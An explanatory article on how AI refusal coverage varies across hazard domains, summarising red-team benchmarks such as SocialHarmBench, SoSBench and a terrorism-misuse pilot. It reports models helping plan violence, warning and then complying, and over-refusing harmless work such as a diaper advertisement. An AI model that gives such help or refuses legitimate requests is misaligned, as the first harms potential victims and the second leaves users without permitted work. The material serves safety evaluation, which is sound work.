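# Uneven safety coverage across hazard domains in language models

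## What does it mean for safety coverage to be uneven?

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to answer questions, draft documents and write code. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Much of the information these models can provide is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, a pharmacist needs to know which doses of a drug are lethal, but a poisoner could use the same information. Developers therefore train their models to decline harmful requests and add other controls around them. A safeguard is any such measure that keeps a model's abilities from being used for harm.

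Researchers who test safeguards sort harmful requests into hazard domains, which are kinds of harm such as biological weapons, environmental crime or surveillance. Coverage is how much of the range of harmful requests the safeguards catch. It is uneven when they catch nearly everything in one domain and much less in another. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute on more than 30 leading systems, describes this unevenness between domains, with biological misuse among the best defended. The same pattern occurs within a single domain, where a model may decline some malicious requests and answer others directly.

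A model's refusal rate does not by itself prove that the model is safe or dangerous, because a model acquires its knowledge separately from its tendency to refuse.

### How a model acquires knowledge and learns to refuse

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the network whenever the model makes a mistake. The resulting base model has a broad store of information and a grasp of context. For text, pretraining consists largely of predicting what comes next. A model gets better at virology as it gets better at predicting virology papers, and nothing in this training distinguishes a vaccine researcher's use of those papers from an attacker's.

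Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests during post-training, which follows pretraining. They train the base model further on chosen examples of good answers, then ask people to rate its outputs and reward the kinds they prefer. For a harmful request, the preferred output is to decline. Developers also write attacks and train the model to resist them. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model which requests to decline. It needs far less computing power than pretraining but much more human labour per example. It also uses different material, so a model can have extensive knowledge of a subject even if its safety training included few examples of declining requests about it.

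Safety training does not delete what the model knows. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim volume of the same international report, distinguishes two strategies. Developers can remove harmful material from the pretraining data so that a dangerous ability never forms, or they can train a model to resist misuse although it has the knowledge. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls the first strategy capability limitation and the second behavioural alignment. Refusal training is a form of behavioural alignment, and there is good evidence that it leaves the knowledge in place. When testers at the UK AI Security Institute got past a system's safeguards, the forbidden answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

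Anthropic's June 2026 launch of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows the separation even more plainly. Both products use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers with the safeguards lifted in some areas. The two had the same capability, which is what a model can do in a domain when nothing stops it, and differed in how much of that capability a user could reach.

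Developers teach knowledge and refusal in separate stages by convention, and some researchers have tried combining them. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes models that learn to reflect on safety during pretraining. It reports that, before any later fine-tuning, one set of attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time against an ordinary base model, and 2.92% and 1.01% of the time against two versions with safety material added. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) tests how well such training lasts. After further training on harmless mathematics problems, models that had learned refusals only in the later stage gave way to attacks almost four times as often as before, while models with safety material in their pretraining barely changed. Refusals added at the end are apparently easy to weaken, even unintentionally.

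### The layers of safeguard and what a refusal test records

Developers combine trained refusals with other safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes how the company prepared its GPT-6 Astra model for release, lists refusals that the model learns in post-training, classifiers that operate on the system as a whole, and efforts to detect and disrupt misuse after it occurs.

A classifier is a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those in a forbidden category. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one such arrangement, in which smaller automated systems check for protected biology requests and harmful outputs. When one of them flags something, the request goes to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. Classifiers sometimes stop harmless questions (false positives) or let harmful ones through (false negatives).

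In account monitoring, a developer looks for signs of malicious use across a user's conversations and can restrict or ban the account. OpenAI also applies a stricter boundary to accounts it rates as higher risk, so the same question may get different treatment depending on who asks. Access limits apply earlier, since they determine who may use a model at all. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the general public in September 2026 but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas like cybersecurity and life sciences. Developers layer these safeguards because each one misses some requests, and a request that gets past one may still be stopped by the next.

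A refusal test covers only part of this arrangement. Researchers send a model a list of harmful requests and measure the refusal rate, the share it declines, and the compliance rate, the share it gives substantive help with. These rates capture trained refusals directly but classifiers only partly, if at all. In the tests for *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, models complied with 21% of requests and returned a non-compliant message for 77%. For the other 2%, researchers received an error because a filter had blocked the request, and they excluded these cases from their analysis. That was reasonable for a study of wording, but a study of coverage would have to count blocked requests as caught. If a classifier hands a request to a weaker model, a tester who misses the switch will attribute the weaker model's answer to the stronger one.

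Testers can hardly detect account monitoring, because it depends on patterns of use over time and may act only after the model has answered. Access limits determine which model a tester can examine, so a tester with only the public version learns little about the restricted one.

A refusal test can therefore understate the total protection on a model that runs on its developer's own servers. An open-weight model is different because its developer publishes it as a file that anyone can run and alter, and that nobody can recall. Whoever runs the file can leave out the classifiers and monitoring, in which case trained refusals are most of the protection. A refusal test measures those fairly well, at least until someone alters the file.

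Refusal itself needs a definition, because some answers carry a warning or appear to decline, then supply the content anyway. A careless count would record this hedged compliance as refusal. The grading rules in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) treat a warning followed by the harmful content as compliance, and a warning without it as refusal. A model may also fail to help because it cannot do the task. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such failures separately from refusals on grounds of harm, and notes that one response can contain both. The distinction matters because, as models improve, the inability will disappear and only the refusal, if there was one, will remain.

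A higher refusal rate is not always an improvement, since a model that declined every request would score 100% and be useless. Over-refusal, or declining legitimate requests, happens when a model treats too broad a range of requests as harmful. *Beyond Safe Data* gives the example of a safety-trained model that would not help design a diaper advertisement because it avoided anything about children's products. Evaluations therefore need to report refusal rates on both harmful and harmless requests from the same domain.

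### Capability, refusal and usable answers

Each hazard domain involves three distinct quantities: the model's capability, its refusal rate, and the share of its answers that are accurate and complete enough to help someone do harm. Capability limits that share, because a model without the relevant knowledge cannot give such answers. A test with safeguards switched on does not measure capability directly.

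More capable models do not necessarily have stronger safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a standard test of scientific reasoning with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort developers put into them.

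A compliance rate can overstate how much harmful help models give. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models with requests about romance scams, the impersonation of executives and identity theft, and graded over 20,000 responses on a scale from 1 to 6. A score of 1 meant a refusal or no response, 2 meant generic information, 4 meant material ready for immediate use, and 6 meant tools that need almost no human direction. Only 5.6% of responses scored 4 or more, while 88.5% scored 1 or 2. A compliance rate would have counted many of the responses that scored 2 as harmful help, even though they were too vague to matter.

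The study also tested models that other people had altered to remove their safety training, and 22.5% of their responses scored 4 or more. The difference suggests that safety training was preventing a good deal of usable help. But more than three-quarters of the altered models' responses still fell short of ready-to-use material, and refusal training explains little of that shortfall. Models of that generation were often not capable enough to do the task, so this finding will become outdated as models improve. A benchmark of terrorist misuse, discussed in the next section, also distinguishes between what a model can do and what it will do.

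A simple formula connects the quantities:

*usable harmful help = (1 − refusal rate) × share of answers that are usable*

The term in brackets is the share of harmful requests that the model answers, and the other term is the share of those answers good enough to help. Their product is the share of all harmful requests that get usable help.

In a hypothetical domain, a model refuses 40% of harmful requests, and 10% of its answers to the rest are usable. Out of 100 harmful requests, it answers 60 and gives usable help on 6. If a later, much more capable model has the same refusal rate but 60% of its answers are usable, it gives usable help on 36. That is a sixfold increase, but a refusal test would give a result of 40% for both models. To get back to 6, the developer would have to raise the refusal rate to 90%.

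Published scoring rules already work in much the same way. The automatic grader from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) gives a response zero if the model refused and otherwise rates how specific and how convincing it is. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives the rule as (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2, with both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. But a convincing answer may be wrong, and in a technical domain a confident error earns a high score and helps nobody, so the usable share has to come from graders who can check accuracy. *AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark for models that carry out tasks with software tools, reports a harm score over all tasks, a refusal rate, and a harm score over only the tasks the model did not refuse. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses the same split. If refused tasks score zero, the overall harm score equals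 (1 − refusal rate) × the harm score over the tasks the model did not refuse.

Developers seldom publish both the share of requests a model answers in a domain and the share of those answers that are usable. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, so total usable help on those tests would increase only if the usable share of answers rose almost fivefold. That share has very likely risen, because Astra is considerably more capable in cybersecurity, but the refusal figures don't show by how much.

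The formula also has limits. It describes only the requests that a model answered, and the ones it refused may have been harder or easier, so setting the refusal rate to zero does not reliably show what an unguarded model would provide. It gives a minor fraud the same weight as a mass poisoning. It also counts requests rather than people. At 6% per request, someone who made ten attempts would have a 46% chance of at least one usable answer if the attempts were independent, which real attempts are not. Finally, a usable answer does not necessarily provide uplift, which is what a person can achieve with the model beyond what ordinary sources would have allowed.

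### What an average hides

Many tests summarize their results as one refusal rate across all domains. Two hypothetical models, each tested on the same number of requests in each of three domains, can both have a mean refusal rate of 70% even if one refuses 70% in every domain and the other refuses 99%, 90% and 21%. If half of the answers in each domain are usable, the formula gives the following figures.

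| Invented domain | Even model: refusal rate | Even model: usable help | Uneven model: refusal rate | Uneven model: usable help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 15% | 99% | 0.5% |
| B | 70% | 15% | 90% | 5% |
| C | 70% | 15% | 21% | 39.5% |
| Mean | 70% | 15% | 70% | 15% |

The two models have the same mean in every column, but someone interested in domain C would get usable help from the uneven model more than two and a half times as often as from the other model. Which model is safer depends on how bad the harms are in each domain and how many people attempt them. If A stands for weapons that could kill thousands and C for petty fraud, a developer might sensibly prefer the uneven model.

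The mean refusal rate also depends on how many requests come from each domain. Suppose a tester who worries mostly about domain A draws 80% of the requests from it and 10% from each of the other two. The uneven model then refuses about 90% of requests overall, though it still answers 79% of the harmful requests in domain C.

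## How much does refusal differ from one kind of harm to another?

Tests of real models have found gaps between hazard domains almost as wide as those of the uneven model in the invented example. In 2024, Zeng and colleagues published AIR-Bench 2024, which sorted 5,694 prompts into 314 risk categories from government regulations and company policies. Models refused far more often in some categories than in others. Developers have since replaced the models it covered, so tests from 2025 and 2026 are a better guide to current models.

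### Seven domains under one procedure

*Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) made the most direct comparison between domains, using the same procedure for all seven: human trafficking, corruption, environmental crime, election interference, labour exploitation, scientific fraud and the design of surveillance systems. Each domain had 20 scenarios, each with two versions: an analytical request to identify a harm and recommend protections against it, and an operational request for help committing the harm. Five models answered every request three times, giving 600 answers per domain and 4,200 in total. The compliance rates come from the 300 operational answers in each domain.

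Bugaud tested five open-weight models from 2024 or 2025: Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3, Mistral Nemo, Meta's Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek R1. Bugaud ran them locally and without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product normally adds), so the results reflect trained refusals and no outside filters. Gemma 3 also judged the answers, rating the harmful guidance in each from 1 to 5. A rating of 3 or more counted as compliance.

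| Domain | Compliance rate (95% interval) | Rated 4 or 5 for harmful guidance | Strong refusal | Recognised the harm but helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trafficking | 14.7% (10.0–20.0) | 1.7% | 91.3% | 4% |
| Corruption | 21.7% (15.0–28.7) | 3.3% | 80.3% | 13% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% (17.7–32.0) | 0.7% | 76.3% | 14% |
| Election interference | 25.0% (18.3–32.0) | 9.3% | 85.3% | 14% |
| Labour exploitation | 49.7% (41.0–58.3) | 5.7% | 46.3% | 39% |
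| Scientific fraud | 69.7% (61.7–77.3) | 21.7% | 43.7% | 53% |
| Surveillance design | 85.7% (79.7–91.3) | 56.7% | 20.0% | 79% |

Compliance ranged from 14.7% to 85.7% across domains, a span of 71 percentage points. The intervals for the four lowest domains overlap, so their order means little. Compliance was clearly higher for labour exploitation, and clearly higher still for scientific fraud and surveillance.

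Models gave substantive help with surveillance almost six times as often as with trafficking. Under a stricter definition of compliance, which counts only ratings of 4 or 5, the rates are 56.7% for surveillance and 1.7% for trafficking, a ratio of about 33. The few answers that helped with trafficking mostly lacked detail, while many of those that helped with surveillance were detailed.

Bugaud also calculated how much of the variation in ratings each factor accounted for, across 700 combinations of model and scenario. The domain accounted for 35.6%, differences between scenarios in the same domain for 26.3%, and the model for 14.6%. The remaining 23.5% came from particular models responding unusually to particular scenarios. Domain and model together therefore accounted for only about half of the variation.

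Individual models had equally wide gaps. Llama 3.3 was the most cautious overall, with an average compliance rate of 16%, but it complied with 51.7% of surveillance requests and no environmental requests. Mistral Nemo, the most permissive, complied with every surveillance request and 26.7% of trafficking requests. Llama 3.3 was therefore nearly twice as likely to help with surveillance as Mistral Nemo was to help with trafficking.

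Compliance also varied widely within domains. Within labour exploitation, models complied with none of the requests about exploiting migrants and with 84.4% of those about monitoring workers. Compliance rates within corruption ranged from zero for obstruction to 38.3% for money laundering, and those within environmental crime ranged from 3.3% to 66.7%. Each of these sub-domains contains only a few scenarios, so the figures are uncertain. But workplace monitoring also appears in the surveillance domain, where models complied with 93.3% of requests about it. The similar results from two separate sets of scenarios suggest that the models were responding to the subject itself.

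Some of the difference between domains may be reasonable. Employers in many countries can lawfully monitor their staff, and helping to design a monitoring system is less serious than helping a trafficker. But that argument has limits, because even monitoring dissent, which had the lowest rate in the surveillance domain, was at 73.3%. Bugaud withholds the scenarios because they could serve as a catalogue of working attacks, so outsiders can't judge whether the requests in different domains were equally serious. The study also doesn't pair each operational request with a lawful counterpart, so it's unclear how much of the caution about trafficking or corruption was over-refusal.

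The exact rates are uncertain for other reasons too. The study is a preprint by a single author, and no person checked the ratings. The main judge was also one of the tested models. Llama 3.3 also judged 140 answers from the other models, and the two judges agreed on whether an answer complied in 94.9% of cases, although they may make the same mistakes. A judge that was too harsh or too lenient overall would shift all seven rates in the same direction. It would create a false gap between domains only if its errors differed by domain, which is possible because each domain had its own scoring guide.

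Bugaud ran compressed versions of the models, storing each internal number in 4 bits so they would fit on a local machine, and compression may affect refusals. Each request had only one wording, and the style of wording differed systematically between the high-compliance and low-compliance domains, so part of the gap may come from the wording. Bugaud chose the domains to differ in how fully criminal law covers them, so a random selection of harms might give a figure smaller than 35.6%.

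### Do other tests rank the harms in the same way?

Pandey, Le and colleagues (2025), in *SocialHarmBench*, examined harms that governments and political movements commit. They put 585 requests in seven categories to eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and scored the answers with two automatic graders: StrongREJECT, from the previous section, and HarmBench, which decides whether an answer carries out the harmful request. The table shows scores averaged across the eight models for plain requests, with no attempt to get around the models' safeguards.

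| Category | HarmBench grader | StrongREJECT grader |
|---|---|---|
| War crimes | 9.0% | 13.4% |
| Human rights violations | 10.2% | 14.6% |
| Political manipulation | 13.4% | 17.8% |
| Censorship | 16.3% | 27.3% |
| Surveillance | 22.8% | 25.9% |
| Propaganda | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| Historical revisionism | 32.4% | 25.2% |

Both graders rank war crimes, human rights violations and political manipulation lowest, in the same order, but they rank the other four categories differently. Historical revisionism is the worst category by a wide margin under HarmBench, while StrongREJECT places it slightly below censorship, surveillance and propaganda. The category that models appear to handle worst can therefore depend on the grader, even when both graders score the same answers.

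One weak model can also distort a category's average. Pandey and colleagues name political manipulation as one of the most vulnerable categories, but Mistral-7B scored 49.4% on it with the HarmBench grader, while the other seven models averaged 8%. The abstract's figures of 97% to 98% for Mistral-7B appear to describe the model after the researchers had attacked it, since its highest score on plain requests was 62.5%.

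*Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, October 2026) studies assistants in smart glasses, which receive video from the wearer's point of view and answer spoken questions. The researchers tested ten models on 2,902 items, each pairing a short real video with a harmful question about it. They sorted the harms into six types: physical, psychological, financial, privacy, sexual and societal. Models generally gave unsafe responses most often on privacy and psychological harms, and least often on physical and financial ones. This pattern was especially strong in Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 4 E4B and Muse Spark 1.2, while VITA-1.5, a smaller model, was more evenly weak across the six types.

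Han and colleagues also compared harms by victim. Gemma 4 E4B gave unsafe responses to 62.9% of requests that endangered the user and to 50.7% of those that endangered another person in view. Several other models had a similar but smaller gap. A test that sorts requests only by topic would not show this difference.

Tests of a single domain also find large gaps. *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, reports on a pilot benchmark of terrorist misuse. The organisation graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. Testers asked single questions in English, with no follow-up and no second attempt after a refusal. Models fully refused 57% of the time.

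The models refused about 80% of requests concerning explosives, but only about a third of those concerning edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security, planning with AI agents, and autonomous operations. If the testers spread their questions evenly over the 26 kinds of misuse in the pilot, each kind received around 95 responses across all models, but only three or four from any one model. The pooled responses are enough to distinguish a refusal rate of 80% from one of a third, but there are too few responses per model to rank the models on a particular kind of misuse.

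In the same pilot, compliance was 17% when a request stated a harmful purpose and 42% when it stated a benign one, with the technical content unchanged. This 25-point difference is large, though smaller than the gap of more than 45 points between explosives and the three poorly covered weapon types. A model should treat a declared attacker differently from a person with a legitimate reason to ask, but it usually can't check whether the stated purpose is true.

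### Recognising a harm and declining to help

Bugaud compared the two versions of each scenario to test whether these gaps arise because models fail to notice some kinds of harm. The last column of the seven-domain table gives the share of model–scenario pairs in which the model scored at least 4 out of 5 for identifying the harm in the analytical version but gave substantive guidance in the operational one. This share was 4% for trafficking and 79% for surveillance. Since compliance on surveillance was 85.7%, the models could evidently explain what was wrong with most of the surveillance projects they assisted.

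However, this was an easy test of recognition because the analytical request included the fact that there was a harm to find. A model might pass it and still fail to recognize the same harm when a user asks for help without mentioning it.

The smart-glasses study used a more neutral test. In separate questions, Han and colleagues asked each model what the user intended to do and whether the action could plausibly cause harm. If the model said it could, it had to identify the victim, explain how the harm would occur, and state the consequence. Graders gave one point for the victim and two each for the explanation and the consequence. A request counted as understood if the model identified the intended action and scored at least three of the five points.

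The share of requests that models understood ranged from 13.7% (VITA-1.5) to 82.8% (Muse Spark 1.2). The nine models in this part of the study refused 50.2% of the requests they understood and 24.4% of the rest. Models were clearly more likely to refuse when they identified the harm, but they still gave an unsafe response to about half of those requests.

The balance between the two failures varied by model. Gemini 3 Flash understood 70.7% of requests and gave unsafe responses to about half of those, so most of its failures came after it had recognised the harm. For all seven open-weight models, the most common outcome was an unsafe response to a request the model had not understood. These fairly small models had to interpret sound and video, which is harder than reading a typed request. Their lack of understanding therefore doesn't conflict with Bugaud's results, which came from larger models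 reading text that pointed out the harm.

All nine models understood harm to the user less often than any other kind. Gemini 3 Flash understood 84.4% of requests that threatened another person in view, but only 46.8% of those that threatened the user. Han and colleagues suggest that models may treat danger to the user as a personal choice. That would explain why models most often judged such requests entirely harmless, but the study didn't test this directly.

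### Differences between products

Bugaud's main results come from open-weight models run without a surrounding product. To see whether the pattern held elsewhere, Bugaud gave the same scenarios to two OpenAI models (GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2) and three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) through GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant that gives access to models from several developers. The assistant adds its own instructions and filters, so the 4,163 scored responses in this part of the study show how the models behave in a product as users encounter it.

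The products complied far less often than the open-weight models. Of the 35 combinations of product and domain, 25 had a compliance rate of zero. Eight of the other ten were in scientific fraud or surveillance, which also had the highest rates among the open-weight models. Scientific fraud averaged 16.4% and surveillance 9.4%, the reverse of their order among the open-weight models. No product complied with any request about trafficking, corruption or elections. Bugaud describes the pattern as identical in shape to the open-weight one, which is too strong because most of the domains can't be ranked when so many rates are zero. The evidence does support the narrower claim that the products' failures were mostly in the same two domains.

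Two features of the test could distort the rates. A coding assistant may refuse requests unrelated to programming, which would make a model seem more cautious than it is in an ordinary chatbot. Content filters also rejected so many of GPT-5.2's requests that some domains had as few as four usable scenarios out of 20. Leaving them out probably overstates GPT-5.2's compliance, including its 40.4% rate on scientific fraud. Its 18.5% rate on environmental crime is even less certain, with an interval from 0% to 44.4%.

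The average rate of helping with harmful requests ran from 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 12.6% for GPT-4.1, and all three Claude models were below both GPT models. Opus 4.7 so rarely helped at all that its gap between recognising a harm and refusing to help with it must be close to zero. Not every capable model, therefore, helps with harms it recognises.

Consumer chatbots varied even more in a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN. In November and December 2025, researchers posing as 13-year-old boys tested ten chatbots on 18 scenarios, including school shootings and political assassinations, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. On average, the chatbots enabled violence three-quarters of the time and discouraged it in 12% of cases, the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*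 reported.

Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Perplexity and Meta AI assisted most often, in 100% and 97% of responses. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most often, in 68% and 54% of responses, according to the news site SOFX. The eight chatbots other than Claude and My AI all helped more than half of the time.

The technology site Gizmodo noted that the test produced 720 responses, or about 72 per chatbot. With samples that small, chance could explain the 14-point difference between Claude and My AI, but not the difference between either of them and Perplexity. Gizmodo also described My AI as a wrapper around ChatGPT, which was among the eight chatbots that usually helped. If so, Snapchat's own instructions or filters may explain some of the difference between My AI and ChatGPT, though chance could too.

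The CCDH results suggest that models don't guard equally well against all requests related to violence. The researchers signalled violent intent through context, then asked about topics such as weapons and locations, which many people ask about for ordinary reasons. A chatbot that considered each question separately would have had little reason to refuse. Similarly, in the terrorism pilot, safeguards covered explosives well but firearms acquisition poorly. Models seem to refuse most reliably when the request itself resembles a well-known threat.

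Claude models did well in all the tests that included them. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest average score in *SocialHarmBench* with either grader, and Tech Against Terrorism ranked Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, as the safest. MiniMax, from China, was close behind. Two Mistral models and the two models with their safety training removed were at the bottom. Whether a model was open or closed didn't determine its rank. In later research by Tech Against Terrorism, three in five models failed its terrorism safety test, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026).

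The minutes in Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026) describe Claude's refusals as evidence that guardrails are technically possible. That seems right, since a weakness that one developer has mostly fixed can't be inherent to language models. But the refusals don't show how much over-refusal came with the fix.

Newer models do not always refuse more. Better Internet for Kids reports that in a separate CCDH test with accounts for 13-year-olds, 43% of ChatGPT's responses contained harmful content on subjects such as self-harm and drinking. When CCDH repeated the questions after GPT-5 launched in August 2025, the figure was 53%.

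### Answers that warn and then help

A refusal rate depends on how the testers count replies that hedge but still comply. In a clear example from the CCDH test, Copilot noted a need for care and then gave detailed advice about rifles, according to Security Management.

Such answers are common enough to change the results. Tech Against Terrorism classed 15% of responses as hedged compliance, the largest category other than full refusal. If the testers had counted those responses as refusals, the refusal rate would have been 72% instead of 57%.

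It is unclear whether the pilot counted hedged answers in its compliance rates, which were 17% for requests with a harmful purpose and 42% for those with a benign one. Each request also had a version that stated no purpose. If the three versions were equally common, and compliance with the neutral version fell between 17% and 42%, overall compliance was between 25% and 34%. But 43% of responses weren't full refusals. Hedged answers could explain the difference if the 17% and 42% leave them out, in which case the true share of users who got the content was higher for both purposes.

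Hedged compliance also seems to be present in Bugaud's results, though the study doesn't report it separately. The judge scored refusal and harmful guidance on different scales, so one answer could score high on both. In six of the seven domains, the strong refusal rate and the compliance rate add up to more than 100%, and for scientific fraud the total is 113.4%. If both rates cover the same 300 answers, at least 13% of the answers on scientific fraud and 10% of those on elections contained both a strong refusal and substantive harmful guidance. Subtracting a refusal rate from 100% can therefore understate how often a model helps.

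The smart-glasses study has a different ambiguity. Han and colleagues define refusal as withholding actionable harmful help, but their scoring guide counts any response with a safety warning or safer alternative as safe. A grader following the guide could mark a warning followed by help as a refusal, which would make models look safer than they are. The guide also counts it as unsafe when a model fails to answer for an unrelated reason, such as being unable to make out the video, which would make models look less safe than they are.

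A useful grading scheme would record separately whether an answer expresses disapproval and whether it supplies the content, because one is not a substitute for the other. In the CCDH figures, Claude discouraged violence in 76% of responses but refused in only 68%, so at least 8% of its responses discouraged the user without counting as refusals.

### What the tests agree on, and why their rates can't be compared

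Each test that sorted requests by kind of harm used the same models and grading rules throughout, and each found large differences in refusal. The rankings are also similar to some extent. Surveillance and privacy requests were among the least refused in all three studies that covered them, while models refused requests that openly concerned trafficking, war crimes or explosives much more often. Elections rank towards the low end in Bugaud's results, as does political manipulation in Pandey and colleagues', which is some reassurance that the rankings reflect more than one researcher's choice of scenarios.

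The measured rates differ widely between the two studies. Bugaud reports 85.7% compliance on surveillance, while the eight models in *SocialHarmBench* averaged 22.8% with the HarmBench grader. The choice of models explains only part of this difference, because it also occurs within one model family. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 complied with about 93% of Bugaud's surveillance requests, while the 12-billion-parameter version scored 31% in *SocialHarmBench*.

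The two studies used "surveillance" for different sets of requests, which was probably a larger factor. Pandey and colleagues excluded requests that could plausibly be innocent, and many of those they kept described political repression openly. Bugaud included workplace monitoring, which often has a lawful purpose.

The severity of the requests varies just as much. Tech Against Terrorism asked about preparing attacks, while some items in the smart-glasses study concern minor breaches of workplace rules. The worst model in that study had an unsafe response rate of 87%, but this doesn't mean it would help with 87% of serious crimes.

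Thresholds for useful help also differ between studies. In the terrorism pilot, about a third of responses gave what Tech Against Terrorism considered usable uplift, meaning help beyond what a web search easily finds. Since 43% of responses weren't full refusals, roughly three-quarters of those must have met this standard. In the fraud study by Mai and colleagues, only 5.6% of all responses contained material ready for immediate use. These two figures can't show whether terrorism is less well guarded than fraud, because an answer can improve on a web search and still be far from ready to use.

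The choice of models also affects every average. Two of the 27 models in the terrorism pilot had lost their safety training, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Excluding them raises the full-refusal rate from the published 57% to about 61%, assuming every model received the same number of requests. Neither figure describes what a typical user would encounter, because most of the 27 were open-weight models and an average over models ignores how many people use each one.

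Finally, the tests covered different layers of protection. Bugaud's main experiment measured only trained refusals, while the Copilot replication and the CCDH test measured whole products. Compliance on surveillance was 85.7% in the open-weight models and 9.4% in the closed products. The difference could come from better safety training, filters or the coding assistant's instructions, and the published results don't separate these causes.

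## Do safeguards hold when a request needs specialist scientific knowledge?

In the tests described so far, models refused most reliably when a request openly resembled a well-known threat, but dangerous scientific requests often don't. A hazardous substance may have many technical names, and a question about it can look like routine laboratory work to someone who doesn't recognise them. A model that relies on alarming words to detect harm could miss a dangerous request that a chemist would recognise immediately.

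### What plainly worded tests miss

AdvBench, a widely used 2023 collection of harmful instructions, takes almost no specialist knowledge to understand, and GPT-4.1's rate of harmful answers on it can be as low as zero. In *SoSBench*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave the same model 3,000 requests about hazardous science, and it answered 50.3% of them harmfully. The scientific content can't explain the whole difference, because the two results came from different graders and the SoSBench requests had already passed a filter that favoured those that drew harmful answers. But a near-perfect result on AdvBench is evidently weak evidence of how a model will handle hazardous science.

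Developers have also had years to train models on requests like those in the older public tests. *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (2026) lists overfitting to such tests as one reason general safety tests suit science poorly, along with mismatched subject matter and thin coverage of scientific threats. Tong, Zhao and colleagues argue in *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) that models have largely learned to avoid prohibited words without understanding what the user intends.

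SoSBench only partly tests whether safeguards hold when a request needs specialist knowledge. GPT-4.1 rated the difficulty of the benchmark's requests and classified 28% as naming the hazard in plain language, 62.2% as using technical terms or formulas, and only 9.8% as needing professional knowledge to recognise the hazard. It rated 56.8% as needing graduate-level expertise to answer. Jiang and colleagues don't report results by difficulty, so it's unknown whether models refused less often when the hazard was harder to recognise.

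### Tests of knowledge and tests of refusal

Some scientific safety tests don't measure refusal. WMDP, a benchmark from 2024, uses multiple-choice questions to measure hazardous knowledge. The questions themselves are harmless, so a well-behaved model should answer them, and a high score indicates extensive knowledge. Two models could have identical WMDP scores even if one refused every harmful request and the other refused none. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) object in *SciHazard* that accuracy scores, which the newer SafeSci benchmark also uses, measure what a model has retained rather than the risk it poses.

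A test's format can affect how models rank more than its stated subject does. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. One multiple-choice refusal test ranked the models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests that graded free-form answers. Across the tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

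Scores on different refusal tests were poorly correlated, with some correlations near or below zero. Refusal may have several dimensions, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the tests are bad. But a good result on one refusal test is weak evidence of a good result on another.

To check whether harmless replies came from refusal or ignorance, Jiang and colleagues asked five models whether they could answer harmless questions about the same scientific terms. The models answered yes for most of the requests that had received a harmless reply. This suggests refusal rather than ignorance, although models' reports of their own knowledge are not very reliable.

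### Violation rates in six sciences

Jiang and colleagues built SoSBench by taking hazardous terms from sources such as fire-safety standards, drug schedules and disease classifications, then having a language model write varied requests around them. They kept 500 requests in each of six sciences and tested 26 models. They measured the policy violation rate, the share of requests that received an answer breaking a written safety policy. GPT-5 graded the answers, and its grades matched human labels on 85% of a sample after the researchers removed unclear cases.

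| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Medicine | Pharmacology | Physics | Psychology | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.4% | 83.4% | 80.6% | 96.4% | 87.2% | 80.6% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.4% | 31.4% | 57.0% | 85.0% | 41.0% | 49.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.4% | 34.2% | 49.2% | 63.4% | 46.6% | 29.4% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5 | 10.8% | 12.2% | 33.2% | 41.8% | 10.4% | 14.2% | 20.4% |
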